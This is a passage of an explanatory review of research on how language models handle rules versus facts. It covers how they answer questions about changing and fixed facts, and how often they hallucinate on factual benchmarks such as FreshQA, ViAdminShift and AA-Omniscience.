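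Merullo and colleagues give an example of a school math problem about sheep in three cities. The original and edited models wrote the same steps and found 20 sheep in Seattle, 80 in Charleston and 160 in Toulouse. Both then added the three numbers, but the original model correctly got 260 and the edited model got 220.

One possible explanation is that a model with 7 billion parameters memorises many sums as separate facts. Another is that it calculates them, but with a mechanism that is easily disrupted and that few other tasks use. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) supports the idea that models calculate. Merullo and colleagues cite it as a reason not to treat every rarely used direction as memorisation, but their own results don't show which explanation is right.

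In either case, the edit seems to separate the parts of the model that are widely used from those that are rarely used. The model mostly kept its ability to name a country's largest city, which is a particular fact, but became much worse at addition, which follows rules. How widely a part is used is more closely related to how often it helps predict the training text than to whether it handles a rule.

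The logic scores also need some caution, because many of the tests offer only a few possible answers and a model that had lost the skill entirely would still get some right by guessing. On true-or-false expressions, the score rose from 76% to 81%, but guessing alone would give about 50%. Merullo and colleagues give one example of an improvement, in which the edited model groups the expression wrongly, works out one part wrongly and still reaches the right answer, "False".

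In a follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of separation in much smaller networks, though it depended on which layer they examined and how. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. When they kept about 45 of the steepest directions in the first layer, the classifier retained almost all of its accuracy on the photographs but gave the assigned label for fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, they could not separate memorisation of the noise from performance on the photographs.

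In another test, Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. The separation was clearer when they measured curvature on correctly labelled images alone than when they included the mislabelled ones. They chose which layers to edit by testing which combination best suppressed memorised text, so their clean ordering of tasks may not hold throughout the model.

### Separate parts or shared parts?

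Researchers have also tried to locate each ability within the model. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) summarises a common view that feed-forward layers in the lower and middle parts of the network store facts, and upper layers combine them in multi-step reasoning. Part of the evidence is that researchers have changed a specific fact by editing feed-forward weights in the middle layers.

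*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a different division, between areas such as language and formal reasoning. The study compared the neurons (individual units of the network) that mattered most for 46 tasks in six models. Switching off neurons selected for one language task cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but affected tasks in other areas by less than 0.5%. Neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning were also largely separate, although they were in the same layers.

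The four areas don't include recalling facts, so the study doesn't directly compare rules with facts. It does group arithmetic with logic and computer code, whereas Merullo and colleagues' edit separated arithmetic from both. Both results could be right, because a direction in the weights involves many neurons, so two skills could share neurons while depending on different directions.

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) gives less support for a separate reasoning mechanism. It looked for neurons specific to reasoning by scoring each neuron's contribution to reasoning and subtracting its contribution to matched text that needed no reasoning. Removing the top 1% of neurons by this score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, while removing the top 1% by overall importance raised it by 0.70. Removing neurons by overall importance also hurt reasoning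 more at 5% and 10%. This suggests that the neurons most important for reasoning are mostly important for everything else the model does too.

A model's internal signals can still differ between the two kinds of question. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts a finding by Hong and colleagues that a single direction in those signals can separate questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for factual recall. This shows that the model represents the questions differently, but not that it answers them by different means. The same paper describes better evidence that models store facts in a distinct form. Berglund and colleagues found that models that have learned a statement of the form "A is B" often fail to infer that B is A, whereas somebody who had grasped the relation as a general rule could use it in both directions.

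Recall and reasoning also work together. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models recall more facts when they write out their reasoning first, partly because they mention related facts that make the answer easier to retrieve. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, giving the model a list of the facts from its reasoning improved its answers even with reasoning switched off. Answering a factual question can therefore involve more than looking up one stored item.

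### More parameters or more text

If each isolated fact takes up its own memory while a rule covers many cases, extra parameters should help more with facts, and extra training text more with rules. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can increase one only by reducing the other, because training takes roughly 6 × p × t operations, where p is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. For example, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 500 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, or one with a billion parameters on a billion tokens.

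Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, and looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training text for each skill. For questions about facts, the best model was larger and was trained on less text than the usual formula recommends. For computer code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning, the best model was smaller and was trained on more text. They noticed the pattern on one group of tests and confirmed it on another they had set aside.

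Roberts and colleagues found that factual questions needed more parameters than code did, but this might have reflected their training text, of which about 58% was rich in facts and only 20% was code. They therefore varied the shares, taking code from 11% to over 80% and factual text from 22% to 85%. For both skills, more text of the relevant kind shifted the best balance between model size and training data towards larger models. But at equal shares, factual questions still needed more parameters than code did, which the researchers explain by saying that facts are harder to compress.

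They could run this check only at the smallest of the nine budgets. Code is also an imperfect stand-in for rules, because a programmer has to remember function names as well as the logic.

Studies of *mixture-of-experts* models, which many leading developers now use, also suggest that models handle rules and facts by different means. These models contain many small networks, called experts, but use only a few for each token, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) found in *Mixture of Parrots* that adding experts kept improving memorisation while reasoning levelled off. They also proved that a model with experts of a given width cannot solve certain problems about graphs (points joined by lines), however many experts it has, although an ordinary model only slightly wider can.

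Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that adding experts could harm performance on mathematics. They trained families of mixture-of-experts models on 125 billion tokens. As the total number of parameters increased, TriviaQA scores rose steadily, but scores on school mathematics problems rose and then fell, peaking at around 20 training tokens per parameter. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering removed the difference.

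*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), the widest test so far, covers much larger models. It uses 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, excluding any that a model could answer by reasoning. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number used for each token, as one would expect if facts are stored across all the experts.

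Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. If developers' large efficiency gains had helped factual recall as much as other abilities, accuracy on facts should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that rewards reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. A small new model may therefore reason much better than an older one of the same size but know no more obscure facts.

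Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which probably strengthened the link between size and score. But SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Li did not compile, gave similar results. Size explained 90% of the variation in scores, and scores at a fixed size hardly rose over time. Only ten models had published SimpleQA scores to compare, however.

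### Teaching procedure before facts

If rules and facts place different demands on a model, teaching some rules first might help. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on short sequences from simple programs that sort a list, remove duplicates or combine two lists. These sequences contain no facts about the world. The models then trained on ordinary text, code or mathematics.

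After just 2.1 million tokens of these exercises, a model needed only 55% of the usual training text to reach the usual loss on web text. For code the figure was 67%, and for mathematics, after 10.4 million tokens of exercises, it was 86%. In a separate test on small models, shuffling the order within the sequences removed the benefit. Larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, also improved, but these are still small by current standards. The follow-up tests covered language, code and common sense, not the recall of rare facts, so they don't show whether learning procedures first leaves more room for facts.

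Jiang and colleagues also kept only some of the layers from the first stage and reset the rest. For pure code, the attention layers provided most of the benefit. For ordinary language, the feed-forward layers did, and keeping only those cut the web text needed from 55% to 42%. Many researchers believe models store facts in their feed-forward layers, but here those layers had learned something useful from data with no facts in it.

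## Do models get changing facts wrong more often than fixed ones?

In most comparisons, models are less accurate on changing facts than on fixed ones, but the gap ranges from under one percentage point to more than 90. The size of the gap depends largely on which facts the researchers chose, whether their answer key was up to date, and how much had changed since the model's training cutoff.

### Capitals, neighbours and football clubs

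MuLan, a 2024 test by Fierro and colleagues, was the first controlled comparison. They took 35 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and wrote roughly 47,000 prompts on widely known subjects for models to complete. Twelve relations had a single fixed answer, such as a country's capital. Ten had several fixed answers, such as the countries that border France. The other 13 had answers that change over time, such as the club a footballer plays for.

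Fixed relations with several answers, such as a country's neighbours, served as a control because changing facts, such as a player's club, also appear with several answers in training text. If the number of competing answers were the whole problem, models would do as badly on neighbours as on clubs.

Fierro and colleagues tested six models with 7 billion parameters each. They scored every answer out of 100 by how well its words matched the answer key, and measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the first token of its answer. The table shows the scores and confidence of three of the models.

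| Model and measure | Fixed, one answer | Fixed, several answers | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, score | 59.1 | 50.7 | 26.6 |
| Llama-2, confidence | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-Chat, score | 56.4 | 50.9 | 32.1 |
| Llama-2-Chat, confidence | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Falcon, score | 50.9 | 45.2 | 17.3 |
| Falcon, confidence | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

All six models did much worse on changing facts than on either kind of fixed fact. For Llama-2, only 8.4 of the 32.5 points lost are due to questions having several possible answers. The chat version's score nearly halved between the first column and the last. Its confidence fell only from 0.88 to 0.79, which would have given a user little warning.

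Outdated answers probably don't explain most of this gap. Fierro and colleagues made sure that changing facts had, on average, about as many correct answers as the fixed facts with several answers. The answer key therefore seems to include former clubs as well as current ones, so a model that named one of Buffon's old clubs would have been marked correct.

The relations also differ in how easy they are to guess. Models did best on relations with few plausible answers, such as a person's native language. A player's football club is harder to guess because there are far more clubs than widely spoken languages. How rarely a subject appears in the training text may matter too. Fierro and colleagues checked for this, using the number of Wikipedia pages about a subject as a rough measure of fame, but only in two further experiments, not for these scores.

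### What the models had learned about change

In one of those experiments, Fierro and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell changing facts from fixed ones, using only a model's internal signals at the end of a sentence that stated the fact. They then tested it on relations that weren't in its training data. When the choice was between changing facts and fixed facts that have several answers, it was right 74–88% of the time, depending on the model. A classifier that used only the wording of the prompts was right 60% of the time.

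They also measured how many bits it takes to send the correct labels to someone who trains the same classifier as the labels arrive. The better the internal signals predict the labels, the fewer bits this takes. With Llama-2 and single-answer facts, the real labels took 537 bits, while labels the researchers assigned to relations at random took 4,722. Fame doesn't explain the result either. Among one group of similarly well-known subjects, the classifiers were right about 85–95% of the time, whereas predicting from fame alone would have been right 46% of the time.

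So these models did represent a footballer's club as the kind of fact that changes. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) directly tests a separate question, whether models register that a particular answer has expired.

In the other experiment, Fierro and colleagues tested how readily models update their answers. They picked facts that a model had given correctly and confidently, then asked again with a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated a new answer. Llama-2 gave the new answer for 73% of changing facts, 65% of fixed facts with several answers and 57% of fixed facts with one. Three other models also gave the new answer most often for changing facts, but the original LLaMA showed the opposite pattern, and Alpaca gave it slightly more often for fixed facts with several answers. The general trend held for the best-known subjects but not for obscure ones.

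*BlindToChange* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which Wallat and colleagues showed models statements that conflicted with the models' memory. The models' written reasoning mentioned a possible change when the fact really had changed, but almost never when the fact was stable. Mentioning a change seldom affected the final answer.

### Questions from chatbot users

Pletenev and colleagues started with questions people had asked an AI chat assistant, whereas MuLan's prompts came from a database. Linguists wrote the answers and labelled each question as fixed or changing, generally treating a fact as fixed if it had not changed for 20 to 30 years. Most of the users' questions had changing answers, so the researchers added 1,449 generated questions to balance the set. The resulting dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 questions. GPT-4.1 translated them from Russian into English, and from English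 into five other languages.

The researchers trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to sort the questions in six standard tests into fixed and changing ones. They then compared how accurately Llama 3.1 8B answered each kind from memory. The relative gap in the table is how much higher its accuracy was on fixed questions than on changing ones.

| Test | Fixed | Changing | Relative gap | Share of questions that change |
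|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 17.1% | 16.8% | 2% | 12% |
| TriviaQA | 66.1% | 58.1% | 14% | 6% |
| Natural Questions | 39.9% | 34.4% | 16% | 18% |
| HotpotQA | 36.7% | 28.2% | 30% | 10% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 44.8% | 34.2% | 31% | 0.1% |
| MuSiQue | 11.3% | 8.0% | 41% | 17% |

The model did better on questions about fixed facts every time, but by much less than in MuLan. The 41% relative gap on MuSiQue is only 3.3 percentage points, because the model got nearly every question wrong. 2WikiMultihopQA had so few questions about changing facts that its gap means little.

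### Outdated answer keys

Part of the remaining gap may come from outdated answer keys. One test from 2023 still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, searched the web for current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five widely used tests. By July 2025, the key was wrong for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions, 37% in TriviaQA and 64% in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

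They also had eight models answer the questions. Depending on the model and the test, 8% to 24% of the answers were right but didn't match the key. For Llama 3.1 8B, which Pletenev and colleagues also used, the figure was 11.4% on Natural Questions and 12.4% on TriviaQA. The gaps between fixed and changing questions on those tests were smaller, at 5.5 and 8.0 points, so the outdated keys could explain both gaps entirely.

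An outdated answer key can also raise a model's score by crediting an answer that is no longer true. But in 70% of the combinations of model and test, Jiang and colleagues found that the answers agreed more often with current facts than with the key, so correcting the keys would usually raise scores on changing questions. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two studies chose their changing questions differently and the web search found the right answer only about 90% of the time.

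Wikidata also contains stale answers. When Li audited questions drawn from it, about 75% of those on company headquarters had outdated answers. For instance, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. MuLan's answers come from Wikidata too, so a model could have lost marks for giving an up-to-date answer.

### Does the label predict errors?

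If questions about changing facts are only slightly harder, knowing that a question is of this kind barely helps predict whether a particular answer is right. This fits the AUROC of about 0.5, roughly chance level, that Pletenev and colleagues got when they used only the label for whether a question's answer changes. Yet they conclude that the label consistently helps. They combined it with five standard measures of a model's uncertainty and report that the label, alone or in combination, gave the best result in 16 of 18 comparisons.

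There are two reasons to doubt this. First, six of the 11 methods compared used the label, so even a worthless label would have been part of the winning method in about ten of the 18 comparisons by chance. Second, much of the label's apparent success comes from AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how many of the top-ranked answers are right as one moves down the ranking. A random ranking scores about the same as the overall share of right answers.

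On TriviaQA, the model got about 66% of answers right, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.66. The label alone scored 0.65. The uncertainty measures scored only 0.50 to 0.54, although their AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.72 were better than chance. A ranking that beats chance on AUROC would very rarely fall so far below it on AUPRC, so the AUPRC figures may contain an error. On Natural Questions, the label's AUPRC was 0.72, well above the random level, but its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

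Labeling questions by whether their answers change over time is more useful for deciding when to look something up. Pletenev and colleagues put 400 of their questions to GPT-4o through its web interface and recorded when it searched. Whether the answer changes was the best predictor of a search, with a correlation of 0.66 or 0.77 depending on whether the labels came from linguists or the classifier. No measure of uncertainty had a correlation above 0.36. A search makes sense for a question about this week's mortgage rate even if the model's remembered answer might be right.

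When asked directly, models can often identify questions whose answers change. Pletenev and colleagues gave 12 models ten labelled examples and asked them to classify other questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, where random guessing scores 0.64, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, but two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 did worse than guessing. The researchers' own small classifier scored 0.91. Its mistakes included classifying the most popular social network as fixed and the area of Liechtenstein as changing. It also had no information about whether a person in a question was still alive, which can determine whether the number of books they have written is final.

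Predicting how soon an answer will change is harder. When Piryani and colleagues asked six models to choose among their twelve classes without examples, the best model chose the exact class 40% of the time. Another was within one class of the right answer 76% of the time. The labels used as right answers are also uncertain, because Llama 3.3 70B generated them and human annotators agreed with 76% of them.

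A model's uncertainty in its answers is a much weaker guide to whether the correct answer changes over time. Across 11 models, Pletenev and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.35 between the two. A model may be able to classify share prices as changing and still give an old price with high confidence.

### Newer models and the date of the test

FreshQA avoids much of the problem with old answer keys because its creators keep revising the answers. As of October 2024, they promised weekly updates on the project's page, FreshLLMs. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) classed an answer as slow-changing if it typically changes over several years and fast-changing if it changes within a year or so. They also included questions whose answers never change and questions that rest on a false premise.

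In April 2023, GPT-4 got 69% of the never-changing questions right, 35% of the slow-changing ones and 14% of the fast-changing ones. Vu and colleagues also divided the questions by whether they needed knowledge from 2022 or later. GPT-4, whose training cutoff was in 2021, got 81% right when they didn't and 15% when they did. This difference is larger than the one between never-changing and fast-changing questions.

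The two divisions overlap. The researchers had encouraged question writers to ask about recent developments, so many fast-changing answers had changed. Some "never-changing" answers were also recent. One question asks whether Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family is in the public domain in the United States. The answer became yes in 2023, after GPT-4's cutoff, and will stay yes.

The figures above count an answer as right if its main claim is correct. Under stricter rules, GPT-4's score on slow-changing questions fell from 35% to 4%. GPT-4 often began its answers with a warning that its knowledge ended in September 2021, and such answers counted as right under the stricter rules only if the fact clearly couldn't have changed. GPT-4 also refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, so its low score there partly reflects refusals rather than wrong answers.

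Later models do better on fast-changing questions, but a large gap remains. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested several models without internet access on a more recent version of FreshQA. The last column here combines never-changing, slow-changing and false-premise questions, and its figures are calculated from the paper's overall and fast-changing scores.

| Model | Fast-changing | All other questions |
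|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.4% | 80.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.4% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 40.9% | 67.9% |

GPT-5.2 got nearly half of the fast-changing questions right from memory. A model may get such a question right because the answer hasn't changed since its training cutoff, or because it guesses the new one. Vu and colleagues give the example of the television series *Succession*, which won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and again in 2022, so a model trained in 2021 could name the latest winner correctly.

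More recent models also get many changing facts right. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models without tools on 418 questions from the April 2026 version of FreshQA, of which 147 were never-changing and 271 were slow- or fast-changing. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall score, 69.5%. Even if it got every never-changing question right, it must have got at least 53% of the others right.

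Models can do far worse on fixed facts than on changing ones if the fixed facts are recent. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own questions about news from November and December 2025, choosing only answers that wouldn't change later. Without internet access, GPT-5.2 got 21.5% right, less than half its score on FreshQA's fast-changing questions. The news questions are harder, because each requires information from several articles. But GPT-5.2 got 74% right once it could search, so it could answer most of them when it had the information.

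Difficulty can also hide the effect of change. On SealQA-Hard, a tougher set of 254 questions that Zhang and colleagues also used, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 28% of the fast-changing questions and about 33% of the rest.

### Thousands of changes on one day

All these tests compare different kinds of facts, such as a capital with a football club. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) instead compares facts of the same kind, only some of which were changed by a reform. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and replaced its 10,035 wards, the smallest units, with 3,321. The few wards that kept their name and stayed in an unchanged province served as controls.

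Phan and Nguyen asked models which province a Vietnamese ward was in, or which present-day ward covered the area of an old one. When the question gave no hint of the reform, GPT-6-Luna was right 97% of the time for wards where nothing had changed and 4% of the time where both the ward and the province had changed. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 99% and 1%. Nearly all of GPT-6-Luna's errors on the changed wards were answers that had been correct before the reform. However, the questions about unchanged wards were easy, because a model could often answer by repeating a name from the question. There were also only 43 wards that were completely unchanged. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models keep giving old answers than that they are accurate about Vietnamese geography.

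Many of the models had learned about the reform. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models and counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of a set of wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation. At least 20 models passed, but when the question didn't mention it, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding only "as of" and a recent month to the question brought six models to 100%.

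The old answer was sometimes reasonable, because a question that names an abolished district might seem to be about the old map. To check this, Phan and Nguyen asked some models about wards by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first 85–93% of the time, so the wording of the original questions probably explains much of their tendency to give the old answer. But when a new ward's name had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province in 82% of cases.

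Phan and Nguyen suggest that the old map dominates because there is much more text about it. They describe a milder form of the same problem, reported in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which examined changes of office-holder in four open models. In 4–10% of these changes, a model preferred the earlier office-holder even though it could produce the later one. Adding a line with the date corrected 61–81% of these cases.

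Outdated answers were also the main error in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). The study tested pretrained models on the latest instance of 18 recurring events, for example by prompting them for the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. The models gave the current answer 4% of the time, a real but older one 81% and an invented one 15%. They never declined to answer.

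Where the date appears makes a difference. Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a conversation. In Phan and Nguyen's test, this helped little when models answered without reasoning first, and 10 of 12 still gave only the old province 68–100% of the time. When models reasoned first and the question itself included an "as of" date, seven of eight never gave only the old province. The date also sometimes caused new errors. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to place unchanged wards in neighbouring provinces, which lowered their accuracy on those wards by 18 to 21 points.

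## Are facts that never change safe to trust?

A novel's author and a painter's birthplace never change, but models often get such facts wrong when few people have written about them. Two studies from 2022 linked a model's accuracy to how widely known a fact is. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly ten documents mentioned both, and over 55% when roughly 10,000 did.

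Kandpal and colleagues found that mentions of a fact in the training data affected accuracy, so harder questions alone don't explain the lower accuracy on rarely mentioned facts. They trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to some of the questions, and accuracy on those questions dropped when the documents were missing.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues tested models on about 14,000 questions and used Wikipedia page views to measure how famous each question's subject was. Models did much better on famous subjects, and larger models improved mainly on those. Nearly all the questions were about facts that don't change, such as who directed a film, so outdated answers can't explain the gap. The later singleton-rate theorem predicts the same pattern.

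### Questions with permanent answers

Models have improved a great deal since 2022, but they still miss many permanent facts. OpenAI compared o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a test for which it required questions whose answers would not change over time, according to its *Introducing SimpleQA*.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that the original set had wrong answers in its key, too many questions on some topics and many near-duplicates. They cut it to 1,000 questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, 22% of the answers are dates, 20% people, 19% numbers and 15% places. These are the kinds of names, dates and figures that the popular claim is about, except that they don't change.

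In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 54.5% of these questions right and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, one of the leading models at the time, got 72.1%. The questions are harder than most that people ask, however, because the compilers chose ones that were difficult for earlier models.

Language models evidently can't always recall a fact that appears on a single page of their training text. Google DeepMind's memory test, FACTS Parametric, uses trivia questions that Wikipedia can answer, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Developers routinely train on Wikipedia, so the models had very probably seen the answers. Yet Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 got only 55.7% right. It declined to answer 13% and got about 31% wrong.

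The FACTS suite also has a search test, with different, harder questions. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory and 55% fewer with search. These figures compare the two models with each other, so they don't show how much search would help either model on the same question.

### Professional knowledge

The broadest current evidence comes from a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. One question asks which Arkansas county contained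 the farm in a 1963 court case, and another asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

Few of the answers are likely to change. The farm will stay in Faulkner County, and questions about software specify the version where it matters. Fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025, so recent events play little part. But the facts are obscure. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested them on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. The error rates therefore apply to difficult questions, and would be much lower for questions about a capital city or Einstein's birthday.

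The models answer from memory. Their instructions tell them that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. A separate model then marks each answer as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a), which gives three measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so a guess improves the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

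Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. The new version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

In autumn 2026, the official results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22 of every 100 questions wrong. It declined the other 10 or answered them only partly. It therefore gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 69%.

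The 69% covers only the questions Fable 5.1 failed to get right. On about two in three of those, it gave a false answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The share of all its answers that were false is lower. For every 100 questions, it attempted about 90 and got 22 of those wrong, or 24%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply about 59 right answers and fewer than 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but the answers Carbon gave were much more likely to be right.

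### Knowing and guessing

Results from September 2026 on the original 6,000 questions show the same contrast among models from three companies. The table gives the number of responses of each kind per 100 questions. The numbers are calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis (2026) for Fable 5.1 and in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) for the other two models. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

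| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 15% | 13% |

All three had net scores of 42 or 43, but Fable 5.1 attempted 93% of the questions, while Argon left many more unanswered. Argon's hallucination rate on the revised test is only 4%, but because the questions changed, this is not evidence that the model improved.

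A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are mostly right. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model when the test launched in November 2025, at 26%, but its accuracy was just 16%. It could answer so few questions correctly that even a modest tendency to guess produced about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones.

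Successive models from the same company show that knowledge and guessing can change separately. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra was four percentage points more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. Sol must have given about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Astra about 19. Most of that drop came from Astra declining to answer more often, since its better accuracy would have brought the number down only to about 34 if it had kept Sol's habit of guessing.

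By contrast, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Its overall score still improved by 7 points.

The step from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, which looks like a gain in knowledge, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers than Fable 5 and also 1.8 more wrong ones. A model that knew nothing new could have produced that result by guessing on a few more questions and getting half of them right. (Anthropic's safety system also passes some requests to older Claude models, so a few of the answers came from those.)

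Accuracy includes lucky guesses and leaves out correct answers that a cautious model withheld, so it only partly reflects what a model knows. Argon's accuracy was five points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older Google model. This may be because Google trained Argon to withhold answers that the older model would have guessed correctly, rather than because Argon knows less.

An experiment by Epoch AI, a research institute, shows how easily models' tendency to guess can change. When it put the SimpleQA Verified questions to models without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku could therefore have answered at most 18% correctly, whatever it knew. Epoch AI then added a short instruction that began "This is a guessing game, not a test" and explained that wrong answers carried no penalty.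 Across the models it tested again, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%, although the instruction could not have taught them any facts.

Training can shift the tendency too. Artificial Analysis tests all models under the same conditions, so the differences between Sol and Astra come from how OpenAI built them, though the scores don't show which part of that process was responsible. Reasoning before answering may help. OpenAI found that its o1 models, which do this, declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and suggested that the o1 models used the reasoning to recognise what they didn't know.

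Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate, which agrees with Li's results on obscure facts. But larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was 51%, one of the lowest at the time.

Both abilities have improved quickly. In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones. The best score was 4.8 and the highest accuracy was 39%. Ten months later, on the same questions, the leading models scored above 40 and Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67%.

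### Differences between subjects

No model was the most reliable in every field when AA-Omniscience launched. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A model's rank could also vary widely between fields. Grok 4 Fast, a less capable model, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

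These results help someone choose a model for legal or medical questions, but they don't show whether models are worse at law than at medicine. Artificial Analysis scales the published scores within each field, from the weakest model to the strongest, so a model can look good in a field where every model does badly. Even unscaled scores would depend on how obscure the questions in each field were.

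The questions also cover both rules and particulars. One is about the type of error that JavaScript produces when a program tries to delete a certain kind of property, which is a rule of the language. Another is about the number of arteries that cross the rim of the pelvis in adult men, which is also a rule because it holds for men in general. Artificial Analysis doesn't report results for the two kinds separately.

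### Rarity or change?

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience show that language models can be unreliable even on facts that never change. They don't show how much of the error comes from the facts being rare, because neither test counts how often each fact appears in the training text. They also have no matching set of changing facts for comparison.

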